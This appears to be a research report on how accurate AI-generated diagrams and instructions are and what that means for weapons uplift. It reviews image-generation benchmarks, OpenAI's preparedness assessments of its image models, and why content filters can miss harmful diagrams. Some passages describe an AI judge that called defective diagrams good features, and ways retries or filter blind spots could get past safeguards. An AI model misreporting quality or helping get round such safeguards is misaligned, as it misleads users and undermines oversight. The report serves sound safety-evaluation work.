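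Newer models both read and draw, which allows a more direct test. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote 646 questions that a model could answer either in text or with a picture. One shows three ducks and two other birds and has the model swap the numbers, in words or in a new image. On questions of world knowledge, OpenAI's entry got 96 percent right in text and 68 percent in pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 95 and 63 percent. On reasoning questions, the scores were 73 and 56 percent for OpenAI and 61 and 31 percent for Google. Pictures didn't always lose, since the Google model followed editing instructions slightly better in images than in text. (In the published OpenAI examples, GPT-5-mini wrote the text and GPT-Image-1 drew the pictures, so that comparison may not be within one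 model. Both companies have since released much newer generators.)

*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes three causes of a wrong picture: the model lacks a fact, fails to reason from it, or has the answer but can't use it when drawing. Good evidence supports the third. *GIR-Bench* (2025) describes a model that could draw New York's Charging Bull sculpture when the request named it, but failed when it had to work out the name from a description. Wang and colleagues also trained three open models on altered facts, through either text or pictures. In most cases, what the models learned in one form barely carried over to the other.

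*GIR-Bench* attributes part of the problem to training data, which pairs captions with finished images and rarely shows the process behind them. Training data for clocks, for example, would include many photographs of dials but few of someone fitting the gears. *What Generation Knows* (October 2026) still describes persistent gaps between the two abilities. Generators that reason in words before they draw should avoid some of these failures, because the drawing stage then receives the answer explicitly.

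A model could also try to sketch the hidden mechanism to help it reason. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) tested how much the quality of such a sketch matters by giving models random noise, plausible but wrong pictures, or accurate ones. Noise interfered with the answers, wrong pictures misled the models, and accurate pictures could help. A model guessing at a clock's insides would probably draw a plausible but wrong picture, which could mislead it.

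### Recalling a design instead of inferring it

The main objection to the gap is that a model may not need to infer anything. Repair guides, textbooks and patents describe how ordinary clocks work. Once a model has recognised the object, it can draw on whatever it has learned about the inside, and a generator with web search can look up the rest. The million possible mechanisms behind the dial then matter much less, because a builder who wants a clock needs only one complete design that works, not the exact one in the photograph.

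Models can recall some things in great detail. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in writing. The pictures failed about 6 percent of the checklist requirements, and the descriptions failed 45 percent. Most of the errors in the descriptions were inventions or wrong details.

This is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found, and the training data probably explains it. Websites often show a film's title next to its poster but seldom describe the poster in full. Aerni and colleagues reproduced the effect by training two open models to draw 600 portraits of invented people from their names. The models drew the right hair and eye colours but did barely better than guessing when asked to state them in words. Whether a model can draw or state a fact seems to depend on the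 form in which it learned that fact. A clock's face appears mostly in photographs, while the tooth counts of its gears are more likely to appear in text, and it is unclear whether a native image generator can use those numbers in a drawing.

A model relying on recall can also combine pieces from different designs that are each correct but don't belong together, as the nine-hour clock illustrates. Copying one complete design avoids this, but the model has to remember or find all of it.

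None of these studies compared a well-documented object with an obscure one of similar complexity, so the effect of documentation has not been measured. The computer-generated parts in *Blueprint2CAD* and *Ortho2CAD* have no manuals for a model to recall, so results on them measure inference and may underestimate how well a model would do with a common product. GPT-5.5 did worst on these parts, as we would expect if documentation helps, but they were also more complicated.

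The gap should therefore give the most protection where good documentation is scarce. If a clockmaker never published a mechanism, a model's drawing of it based on a photograph of the dial will be a guess, however realistic it looks. Likewise, the protection for a weapon depends on how much of its design is public, which can't be judged from how realistic the exterior looks in a generated image. Where a design is well documented, the gap offers little protection, but the builder may also be able to find the same information without an image generator.

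## How accurate generated diagrams and instructions are

GPT-Image-2, the OpenAI generator behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, got 74.6 percent of its pictures entirely right on one benchmark and 10.2 percent on another. Both benchmarks use harmless material. The second result supports the premise that generated instructions are inaccurate much more than the first does, so the generator's apparent accuracy depends a lot on how the researchers chose their test pictures.

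### Drawing problems from exams

The higher score comes from *GenExam*, a drawing exam. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) narrowed about 40,000 images from exams, textbooks and existing datasets down to 1,000 problems in ten subjects, ranging from mathematics and chemistry to music and history. The subject closest to instructional images is engineering, which includes mechanical and civil. Each problem has a prompt of about 75 words, a reference picture and a marking scheme of 3 to 14 yes-or-no questions. One question might be whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms.

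GPT-5 grades the pictures. It answers the questions with the reference picture at hand, then rates the generated picture's spelling, readability and logical consistency from 0 to 2. Logical consistency includes, for example, whether a labelled coordinate matches the point's actual position. The strict score is the share of pictures that pass every question and get a 2 on all three ratings. A rating of 2 allows tiny flaws, but a single arrow in the wrong direction fails a picture. The relaxed score gives partial credit.

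Five experts also graded 250 pictures generated by GPT-Image-1, and GPT-5's grades matched theirs on 88.5 percent of the questions. Each problem has about seven questions on average, so GPT-5 will sometimes fail a good picture or pass a bad one.

| Generator | Engineering, strict | Engineering, relaxed | All subjects, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 13.1% | 65.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 44.1% | 86.4% | 42.5% |
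| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 71.2% | 95.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (open) | 4.5% | 42.9% | 1.5% |
| FLUX.2 dev (open) | 2.7% | 48.9% | 2.4% |

The other open models didn't get a single engineering drawing fully right. OpenAI launched GPT-Image-1 in March 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro Image, nicknamed Nano Banana Pro, that November. By then, a judgment of the premise based on GPT-Image-1 would have been badly out of date. GPT-Image-2, which scored 74.6 percent, followed in April 2026.

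The gap between Nano Banana Pro's strict and relaxed scores suggests that most of its failures were near misses. On the engineering problems, it averaged 1.95 out of 2 for both spelling and readability, and 1.85 for logical consistency. Readers used to be able to tell from garbled lettering that a diagram was unreliable, but they get no such warning when the labels are clear and one is in the wrong place.

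The type of drawing also mattered more than the difficulty of the subject. Nano Banana Pro's strict score was 73 percent on problems requiring easy subject knowledge and 67 percent on those requiring hard knowledge. But the score ranged from 86 percent on maps to 57 percent on geometric shapes and 51 percent on chemical structures, where every line has to meet the right point.

### Prompts chosen because models fail them

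The lower score comes from *GenOlympiad*, published in October 2026, which has 801 prompts in nine categories. One prompt is for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, and another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Software first checks the easy requirements, such as whether the picture contains dice, and then an average of 2.2 hard ones. The strict score here is the share of pictures that meet all the hard requirements, excluding pictures in which the software couldn't find the relevant objects.

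Nano Banana Pro scored highest among the image generators, at 23.9 percent. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, released in September 2026, scored 14.9 percent. The table gives strict scores for these two and for two other ways of making the pictures.

| System | All prompts | Spatial and 3D reasoning | Physical consistency | Prompts that need a calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 11.2% | 13.1% | 38.1% |
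| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 18.4% | 8.1% | 6.5% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5% | 26.7% | 25.6% | 58.4% |

The spatial prompts test perspective and flat patterns that fold into solid objects. The physical prompts test gravity, optics and stress, such as whether jets of water from different heights land in different places. Assembly drawings depend on both abilities, which are among the generators' weakest, though they are improving. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 1.3 percent on the spatial prompts.

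Much of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from what they excluded. GenExam left out images with too many components, partly because generators of the time couldn't produce them, while *GenOlympiad* left out tasks that generators could already do. An AI model brainstormed about 1,600 tasks for *GenOlympiad*, starting from examples that GPT-Image-2 had typically failed. *GenOlympiad* then tested five generators on them, including GPT-Image-2, and kept only tasks on which fewer than three got full marks and the average score was below 35 out of 100 (or below 60 if at least one generator had scored zero).

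They told the AI to avoid a prompt for three meshing gears with 10, 20 and 40 teeth, each starting with one red tooth pointing up, shown after the smallest gear had made a full turn. OpenAI's models handled such gear ratios reliably, so the task was useless for finding the limits of image generators. Avoiding such tasks leaves out an ability that would be useful to someone building a clock.

The prompts also differ in how much of the answer they contain. GenExam's prompts describe the kind of figures found in textbooks. The rules for writing *GenOlympiad* prompts required each one to omit at least one part of the answer, so that the generator had to work it out.

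Neither score therefore estimates how often an ordinary how-to diagram is right. A labelled drawing of a standard woodworking joint resembles an exam problem, and the best generators would probably get most such drawings right. An exploded view of an unfamiliar machine, with every part at a consistent angle, is more like the prompts they fail.

### Working out the answer and drawing it

The two lower rows of the table help to show where the errors arise. In the first experiment, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it. With the same generator and marking, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 percent. Prompts that need a calculation improved by far the most. For the dice prompt, for instance, a language model can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and list them, so the generator only has to draw the dice.

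Better wording alone doesn't explain the gain, because PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for rewriting image prompts, raised the score only to 15.1 percent. The stronger language model seems to have helped by solving part of the problem, which fits the earlier evidence that a generator can have the answer in words and still fail to use it in a picture.

Rewriting spatial prompts didn't help, and the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 percent. Some of that drop may be chance, since a second run without rewriting scored 16.5 percent. A language model can work out which hole a screw belongs in, but the image generator has to draw the hole on the correct side of the part and keep it there when the view changes.

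Commercial products increasingly include this kind of help. ChatGPT's thinking mode reasons about a request before drawing, so its users may get results closer to the higher figure. Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation limitations* recommends that developers generate the text first when a picture will contain text. Search and reasoning together had a smaller effect in Google's tests of its Nano Banana 2 model. When people compared infographics for factual accuracy, the model was rated 1114 with both switched on and 1074 with both off. By the usual Elo formula, the version with both on would win about 56 percent of the time.

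In the other experiment, a language model, GPT-6 Astra, was used instead of an image generator. It wrote a web page of drawing commands, and a browser turned them into a picture. The pictures scored 40.5 percent, well above every image generator. Code suits exact requirements because a program that has to draw 35 beads can count to 35. On prompts about quantities and precise measurements, GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8 percent and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 13.2 percent. The coded pictures were less attractive, averaging 4.6 out of 10 for looks against 5.5.

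This result counts against the premise in one respect, because image generators' errors don't limit how accurate AI-drawn diagrams can be. However, a person who gets a correct diagram this way gets that help from a language model, which a fair baseline for judging an image generator usually already includes. Even GPT-6 Astra failed on about three-quarters of the spatial prompts.

### Looking right and being right

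A wrong diagram does less harm to its reader if it looks wrong. In *SciDiagBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how closely a generated diagram's appearance matches its accuracy. They gave four AI systems a scientific paper and a caption and had them draw the diagram. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each result with the paper's published diagram, without being told which was which. A score of 0.5 means the two were equally good, and a lower score means the published one was better.

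The judge scored a diagram's layout separately from its logic, and the appearance of its elements separately from their content. Three of the four systems scored higher for layout and appearance than for logic and content. Paper2Figure, for example, scored 0.49 for layout but 0.41 for logical accuracy, and 0.49 for the appearance of elements but 0.40 for the accuracy of their content. For PaperBanana, the best system, the gaps were only 0.01 or 0.02. The exception was AutoFigure, which scored lower for the appearance of its elements than for their content.

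Three doctoral students also compared the published diagrams with those of the simplest system. They preferred the published diagram in 70 of 105 pairs, mostly by a slight margin. The system scored 0.62 on graphical abstracts, which summarise a paper in a picture, but only 0.37 on illustrative cases, which must work through a concrete example correctly. Instructions for building a particular bridge are more like an illustrative case, while an infographic about how bridges work is more like a graphical abstract.

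The researchers were studying scientific illustration, and they excluded mechanical CAD drawings and chemical structures because specialised software is better suited to them. These scores therefore don't cover the drawings a weapon builder would most want.

They also found that an AI judge can miss defects in diagrams. Of the 110 diagrams that AutoFigure drew, 98 had severe defects, such as missing characters or overlapping text. GPT-5.4 failed to identify the defects in 52 of the 98, and in 39 of those 52 it described them as good features and gave the diagrams high scores. A novice who asks a chatbot to check a generated diagram may get similar reassurance, and a bracket drawn the wrong way round is much harder to notice than overlapping text. Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter than GPT-5.4 and agreed with the students about which diagram was better in 86 percent of pairs.

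### Instructions spread over several pictures

An assembly guide usually needs several panels, and they have to be consistent. A hinge on the left in panel 3 has to stay on the left in panel 4 unless someone has turned the part over.

In *InstructionCrafter*, Okamoto, Iizuka and Fukui (2026) built a model that turns two to eight written steps into a matching set of pictures. They trained it on picture sequences from how-to videos about cooking, cleaning, repairs and similar tasks. It is a small research model whose pictures are only 256 pixels across, so its scores are weak evidence of how well ChatGPT or Gemini would do, though we can still learn from its difficulties.

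One difficulty is illustrating each step well while keeping the object consistent between panels. If a generator draws each step separately, the object may change colour or shape. Repeating the same picture in every panel avoids this but shows no progress. Okamoto and colleagues measured how often a picture matched its own step better than any other step in the set. This was true of 61 percent of pictures from Stable Diffusion, which drew each step separately, and 46 percent from InstructionCrafter. But InstructionCrafter's panels were more consistent, scoring 0.53 to Stable Diffusion's 0.41 on a scale where identical pictures score 1.

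Frames from the real videos matched their own steps only 35 percent of the time. Footage of someone assembling a chair shows a lot besides the current step, while a generator tends to draw what the caption describes. A generated panel can therefore score higher on this measure than a photograph of the actual procedure and still show the procedure incorrectly.

The model failed outright on two kinds of instructions. It couldn't illustrate abstract ones with words such as "maintain", "keep" or "learn", and it struggled with scenes that require expertise, such as testing the frequency response of electronic equipment. The other methods in the comparison failed on these too. In a woodworking guide, a picture of "keep the clamps on for an hour" would look the same as the picture for the step before it. The reader needs to know how long to wait, so a generator that can write text should print the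 time.

Fifteen people compared sequences from InstructionCrafter and competing methods, but none of them carried out the steps. Across the competing methods, the participants' preferences matched consistency and image quality more closely than faithfulness to the steps. Here too, people may prefer the sequence that looks better over the more accurate one.

The leading commercial generators have some of the same problems. Google's model card for Nano Banana 2, from February 2026, lists the same limits as Google DeepMind's card for Nano Banana Pro from three months earlier. Both cards list weaknesses in small text, left and right, 3D reasoning, and factual accuracy. They also say that characters may change between a reference picture and the output, and that the generators only partly follow marks drawn on a picture and sometimes leave the marks in. Yet both recommend the generators for "intricate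 diagrams". Google Cloud adds that a model may not produce the number of images a user asked for, so an illustrated guide could be missing pictures.

### The chance that a whole set is right

Suppose someone asks for a ten-panel guide to building a wooden nest box for birds, and each panel has a 70 percent chance of being right. That is about Nano Banana Pro's strict score on GenExam. If errors in different panels are independent, the chance that the whole guide is right is

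$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

or about 3 percent. This calculation is the best numerical argument for the premise, but its result depends heavily on the first number. At 95 percent per panel, the whole guide would be right 60 percent of the time. At Nano Banana Pro's 23.9 percent from *GenOlympiad*, it would be right about once in 1.6 million attempts.

Errors in the panels are also probably not independent, because all ten panels show the same object. A generator that has learned the structure of nest boxes well will probably draw most of the panels correctly, and one that has learned the wrong way to attach the roof may repeat the mistake in every panel that shows it.

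GenExam's engineering results allow a rough test of whether errors cluster within a single picture. GPT-Image-1.5 earned 84 percent of the marks on the yes-or-no questions. If its errors had fallen at random over 6.9 questions per picture, about 30 percent of the pictures would have had none. In fact 44 percent were entirely right, even with the extra requirements on spelling, readability and consistency. GPT-Image-1 earned 62 percent of the marks, which predicts 4 percent of pictures without errors, and got 13 percent. Its mistakes tended to occur together. For Nano Banana Pro the prediction is 70 percent and the result was 71 percent, so its rarer mistakes were close to independent. (The questions carry different marks and their number varies, so small differences mean nothing.)

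Errors also tend to recur on the same tasks. *GenOlympiad* ran GPT-Image-2.5 twice on 801 tasks, and 702 of them, or 88 percent, got the same score both times. If every task had been equally likely to succeed, the two runs would have agreed on whether a task passed or failed about 75 percent of the time, and on its exact score less often. The generator could evidently do some tasks but not others.

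The table shows how much these and other departures from the simple calculation could change the result for the nest box. Each row starts from an average of 70 percent per panel.

| Assumption | Chance that the whole guide is right or usable |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 3% |
| Half of all guides are easy (95% per panel) and half are hard (45%) | 30% |
| The user tries each panel three times and always recognises a correct one | 76% |
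| The user redraws each panel until an AI judge that is right 68.4% of the time approves it | 16% |
| The same, with a judge that is right 91.5% of the time | 68% |
| The user makes one attempt, and half of the faulty panels are good enough to work from | 20% |

Retries make the largest difference, but only for someone who can tell a good panel from a bad one. A novice might use an AI judge for this. *GenOlympiad* tested AI judging on 117 difficult questions about generated pictures. A model that only looked at the picture agreed with people 68.4 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5 percent when software first marked the relevant objects and lines and checked that the marks were in the right place. The full procedure is slow because it needs about 60 readings per picture and someone has to write a checking program for each prompt.

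Both rows with a judge assume that every new attempt has an independent 70 percent chance of success. If the generator can't draw one of the panels, every retry will produce another wrong panel. The judge with 68.4 percent accuracy would approve about one in three of these, so a user who kept trying would soon have an approved panel that was still wrong. Picking the best version of each panel from separate attempts can also produce a guide whose panels are each correct but show slightly different nest boxes.

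However, a strict score counts errors that wouldn't matter to a builder. On GenExam, a few misspelled labels can fail a picture even if a builder could easily guess the words. Builders can also notice some errors as they work. If panel 4 shows the floor too wide for the walls, the builder will find that it doesn't fit and can trim the board. Errors that cause no trouble during the work are harder to recover from. If the guide leaves out the drainage holes in the floor, every part still fits, and the builder won't notice the mistake until after heavy rain. No one in these studies built anything from the pictures, so the scores don't show how often people recover from a bad diagram. The same uncertainty would apply to scores on dangerous subjects, which developers test separately.

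## Developers' tests for weapons-related knowledge in images

In 2023, OpenAI's red team judged DALL·E 3's scientific pictures too inaccurate to help with dangerous work. In April 2026, a bioweapons expert judged some pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI appears to have published more about this kind of test than any other developer, but it has released few of the numbers needed to interpret the results.

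### The 2025 warning

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it listed three abilities that created new risks: transforming pictures that users upload, producing pictures that look like photographs, and following detailed instructions, which included drawing "instructional diagrams". In discussing these abilities, OpenAI warned about weapon schematics and about altered photographs that harm the people in them.

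The warning didn't lead to a new assessment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm. According to a footnote, the launch triggered no evaluations beyond those OpenAI had run on GPT-4o, which had been public since May 2024. This assumes that pictures don't give people anything dangerous that the earlier evaluations would have missed. That assumption is plausible because the generator draws on the language model's knowledge.

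OpenAI did test whether the system followed its content rules. Outside testers tried to get round the safeguards, and the company turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests. These tests measure how well the safeguards work, not how capable the generator is. For example, if the rules banned instructions for making yoghurt and the generator drew an infographic with every temperature wrong, that would count as a failure of the safeguards. The same infographic would be reassuring in a capability test, because nobody could make yoghurt from it.

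### What "High capability" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "High capability" is the level at which a model needs stronger safeguards before release. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it summarised this threshold for biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

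The novice in this definition has some training. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, from June 2025, quotes a fuller version that refers to "novice actors with basic relevant training". Someone who has taken a laboratory course might qualify, and could fill some gaps in an infographic that most people couldn't. A picture could therefore matter for the threshold even if it is useless to the average user.

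The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also measures a model's help against an unusual baseline, what people could do with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A picture that only repeats what a current chatbot would write could therefore count toward the High threshold, even though it gives no extra help to someone who already has the chatbot.

OpenAI can also treat a model as High without establishing that it has crossed the threshold, as it did with GPT-5's reasoning model in biology and chemistry. "Treated as High" therefore describes a decision about safeguards rather than a test result.

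### The expert review of Images 2.0

For its April 2026 assessment, OpenAI did not test cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It reasoned that image models can't create and run code in a way that would let someone scale up cyberattacks or speed up AI development.

In the biological and chemical category, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce infographics and other pictures that could help a novice make dangerous substances, such as biotoxins (poisons produced by living things). A bioweapons expert reviewed the pictures and found them accurate enough "in limited cases" to potentially help a novice with harmful tasks.

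The expert's review is better evidence about weapons than any score on exam diagrams, because the expert looked at pictures about weapons. It shows that generated instructions are sometimes accurate enough to matter. What more it shows depends on details OpenAI hasn't released, including the number of prompts, the number of pictures and how many of them the expert considered accurate. "Limited cases" could mean 2 pictures out of 20 or 2 out of 2,000.

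(The same system card mentions 772 images related to biological risk. OpenAI used those to test its filter, and they don't tell us how many pictures the expert saw.)

The rate matters because users can try again. OpenAI says the Flare version of its newer Images 2.6 model can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, which is up to 600 an hour. If one picture in 100 were accurate, an hour of requests would produce about six accurate pictures. If one in 10,000 were, a user would need nearly 17 hours on average to get one, and would then have to recognise it among thousands of others. These figures ignore filters and usage limits, but they show that the same two words could describe very different levels of risk.

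A very low rate could also come from mistakes by the reviewer. Suppose the expert saw 500 pictures, none of them good enough to help, and wrongly approved one in 100. The result would be

$$500 \times 0.01 = 5$$

accurate-looking pictures, which someone could fairly describe as limited cases. If a second expert made mistakes at the same rate but independently, we'd expect both to approve the same bad picture only $500 \times 0.01^2 = 0.05$ times. Real experts' mistakes would overlap more than that, because some pictures are more misleading than others. Still, a second opinion would make the finding much stronger, and OpenAI mentions only one expert. The expert might equally have rejected some pictures that would have helped.

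An expert may also judge instructions accurate when a novice couldn't use them. For example, an infographic might say to heat milk to 85°C, let it cool, stir in a spoonful of live yoghurt and keep the mixture warm overnight. Someone who runs a dairy would see nothing wrong with it, because they know that "cool" means about 43°C here and may not notice that the infographic doesn't say so. A beginner might add the live yoghurt at 70°C, which kills the bacteria, and end up with warm milk. The possibility of such gaps is one reason to take the word "potentially" in the finding seriously.

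The source of the accurate content also matters, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the pictures that worried the expert came from the standard mode or the thinking mode, which can search the web. If the thinking mode found a public page and redrew it, the picture added little to what the user could have found with the same search. If the model combined facts that are hard to find together, the picture added more. OpenAI doesn't report comparing the pictures with written answers to the same requests, so readers can't tell from the review which of these happened.

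OpenAI responded by setting its safeguards as if the model had High capability in biology. It wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy and applied it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. The framework puts biological and chemical risks in one category, but the company's conclusion and new policy refer only to biology, and it reports no separate result for chemical weapons.

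Developers have good reasons to keep the prompts and pictures secret, since a collection of accurate ones would be dangerous. Publishing the totals would be much safer, because knowing that an expert approved 4 pictures out of 300, for instance, wouldn't help anyone make a toxin.

### Exam questions for Images 2.5

In September 2026, OpenAI tested both versions of its next model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, with a different method. It gave them questions written for language models, and they drew their working and answers as images. OpenAI marked only the final answers, using the same criteria it uses for language models. Neither version crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

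In April the company excluded cybersecurity from its tests because image models can't run code, but in September it excluded only AI self-improvement. It gives no reason for the change, but the change makes sense because an image model can still draw a page of code, which a person can copy out or have another program read. This would be an odd way to get help with a cyberattack, since chatbots write code directly, but testing for the ability is safer than assuming the model lacks it.

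The two assessments don't show whether the risk fell between April and September, because their results aren't comparable. OpenAI never reported that Images 2.0 had crossed the High threshold, only that it would apply safeguards as if it had. It also doesn't report putting the exam questions to Images 2.0 or showing an expert the infographics from Images 2.5, either of which would have given some idea of the trend. A fall in risk would be surprising, since OpenAI says Images 2.5 draws more accurate infographics than Images 2.0.

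The results can also differ without either being wrong. A model might draw a few accurate infographics about well-documented procedures but do badly on difficult questions. Another might answer difficult questions correctly but draw poor diagrams, because a correct answer may be a single word.

OpenAI doesn't name the tests it adapted. For comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a virology troubleshooting test. To answer questions of this kind, the model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. A harmless equivalent is explaining why a batch of yoghurt was still liquid after 12 hours. The answer, "the milk was too hot when you added the live yoghurt", fits in one short sentence and doesn't need a drawing.

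If OpenAI gave Images 2.5 tests like these, it was measuring help that a one-page infographic usually omits. A low score would support the view that pictures leave out much of what a novice needs. But the grading counted only the final answer, so the quality of a diagram elsewhere in the picture would not have affected the score.

The method may also underestimate the image model's knowledge. A language model can reason for thousands of words before it answers, but an image model has to fit its reasoning legibly into one picture. OpenAI's models also did much worse on questions of world knowledge when they answered in pictures instead of text. Some of that loss would limit misuse in practice too, because users would also get wrong pictures. But someone who wants a simple infographic doesn't need a page of written reasoning with it, so the test may be harder than the real task.

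A ChatGPT user may also get the kind of language-model help that more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score on *GenOlympiad*. OpenAI's description of the September tests doesn't make clear whether the image models had this help. If they didn't, the results may be lower than ChatGPT would get in ordinary use, although the extra ability would come from the language model rather than the image model.

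OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 language models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Two months later, the company's image models tested below both thresholds. We would expect this difference if images convey dangerous knowledge less well than text. However, the comparison is loose, because the High classification is a decision about safeguards, while the image models' result comes from tests.

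Scores would be more informative than the statement that neither version crossed the threshold. If a model needed 60 percent to count as High (OpenAI hasn't published the real figure for these tests), models scoring 15 and 58 percent would both fall below the threshold, but the second model's successor might well cross it. Image generators are improving fast enough for this difference to matter. On GenExam, the strict score of OpenAI's generators rose more than fivefold between models launched 13 months apart.

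Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept the safeguards because the results were close to a level of concern or as an ordinary precaution. Either reason would be sensible. OpenAI had already written the image-specific policy for Images 2.0, so keeping it probably had few downsides beyond wrongly blocking some biology diagrams.

Images 2.6 followed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, but the page's one-line summary includes no biology or cyber results. The results for Images 2.5 shouldn't be assumed to apply to the new model, partly because it can also make short animations. An animation can show how to fold live yoghurt into milk without beating it, which is difficult to show in a still image. A test that grades written answers in a still image wouldn't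 measure that ability.

### Google and other developers

Google relies on safety assessments of the Gemini language models on which its image generators are based. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-4o in March 2025. The argument for this approach is that an image generator can draw only what the underlying model knows, and that it loses some of this knowledge when it produces images. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image fits this pattern, since it did worse on world-knowledge questions in pictures than in text. If this were always true, an assessment of the language model would set an upper limit on what the pictures could reveal.

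The exceptions are visual details. ChatGPT-5, for example, drew the details of film posters far more accurately than it described them. A model may likewise be able to draw how the parts of a machine fit together without being able to explain it, and a text-only test would miss this knowledge. Film posters are very different from technical drawings, and nobody has shown that the effect extends to anything dangerous, but it means the text assessment is not a strict upper limit on what a model can show in images.

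A developer that applies its language model's assessment to an image generator can still make cautious decisions. OpenAI was already treating its leading language models as High in biology when it released Images 2.0, so giving the image generator the same status would have led to the same decision about safeguards without consulting an expert. The expert's review was useful because it showed that the concern applied to actual pictures. A developer that reuses an assessment also has to make the safeguards work for pictures, and OpenAI found that it needed a separate version of its biological policy for them.

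Comparable public assessments from xAI, Microsoft, Black Forest Labs and Chinese developers are hard to find. Companies with their own chatbots could at least follow Google in relying on an assessment of the chatbot, but Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, specialises in image generation and has no such assessment.

For now, the best reassurance about many openly available generators is that they draw badly. On GenExam, every open model got fewer than one in 20 engineering drawings entirely right. This protection lasts only until someone releases a better open model. Publishing an assessment before that release would be especially valuable, because the developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

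### What each kind of test can detect

The yoghurt example makes it easier to compare the methods. The last row describes a trial that none of these image assessments included.

| Method | What it would reveal about yoghurt | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An expert reviews generated pictures | Whether the temperatures and steps are right | Whether a beginner could follow them, and whether a cookbook already contains them |
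| The model answers exam questions in a picture | Whether it can work out why a batch failed | Whether its diagrams are correct and clear |
| The developer relies on tests of the language model | Whether the chatbot knows how to make yoghurt | Mistakes and visual details that appear only in pictures |
| Beginners try to make yoghurt, with and without the picture | Whether the picture leads to more successful batches | Whether the result carries over to harder or more dangerous tasks |

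The first three methods all examine the model or its pictures, but uplift is a change in what a person can do. A person could fail with a correct infographic because they own no thermometer, or succeed with a faulty one because they notice that the milk is too hot to touch.

A trial with people is expensive, and for dangerous subjects it has to use harmless substitutes. A cheaper improvement would be to give the expert two answers to each request, one drawn by the image generator and one written by a chatbot, both with safeguards off. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the expert found the picture accurate enough to help in 8 cases and the text in 40. The most important number would be how many of those 8 requests the chatbot failed to answer adequately. If there were none, the pictures would add nothing to the chatbot's content, though they might still present it more clearly. If there were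 6, the pictures would deserve much more attention than their low success rate suggests. The developer could publish all of these numbers without releasing any pictures.

### Conventional weapons and engineering drawings

OpenAI's 2025 warning mentioned schematics, which suggests devices more than biological agents. The company's later capability tests covered biology and cybersecurity. Neither of the two 2026 assessments includes a test on conventional weapons, such as firearms, or on whether an engineering drawing is good enough to build from. No other major developer appears to have published such tests for its image generator.

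The scope of the Preparedness Framework helps to explain this. It covers severe harm, which the April 2025 version defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most conventional weapons that one person could build would cause far less harm than that. A company can still ban instructions for making them, and test whether its filters enforce the ban, without measuring whether the drawings would work.

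The biology results are a poor substitute for tests of mechanical drawings. An infographic about a biological procedure consists mostly of quantities, times, temperatures and the order of steps, which a generator can convey if it prints text correctly, even if it draws the equipment crudely. A mechanical drawing depends much more on geometry, which is still one of the generators' main weaknesses. A model could therefore produce a few worrying biology infographics and be almost useless for machine parts. A later model with much better geometry could become more useful for machine parts while its biology score stayed the same.

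Developers could test whether an image generator gives usable building instructions without asking it to draw a weapon. They could have it produce dimensioned drawings of a bicycle pump, which has a sliding seal, a valve and several parts that must fit closely. Engineers could check every dimension and whether the views agree, and a machinist could try to build the pump from the drawings alone. Because a pump is harmless, developers could publish the prompts, drawings and failures in full, and outsiders could repeat the test on each new model.

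## Whether image generators refuse, and whether filters catch harmful diagrams

OpenAI treats its image generators as High capability in biology, but this protects people only if the safeguards stop the kind of picture that worried its expert. A generator can refuse a request, or a filter can block the picture after it is made. Developers built many of these safeguards for disturbing pictures, and diagrams don't usually look disturbing.

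### Harm from what a picture enables

Suppose a company forbids its image generator to help anyone knit a sweater. A filter trained on photographs of sweaters would block a picture of a finished one. It would probably let through a knitting chart, a grid of symbols showing which stitch to make next, even though the chart is what the company wanted to stop.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of risk functional visual harm, meaning risk from what an image enables someone to do rather than from what it depicts. An image can be harmful in both ways, but a functionally harmful one may contain only boxes, arrows and lettering.

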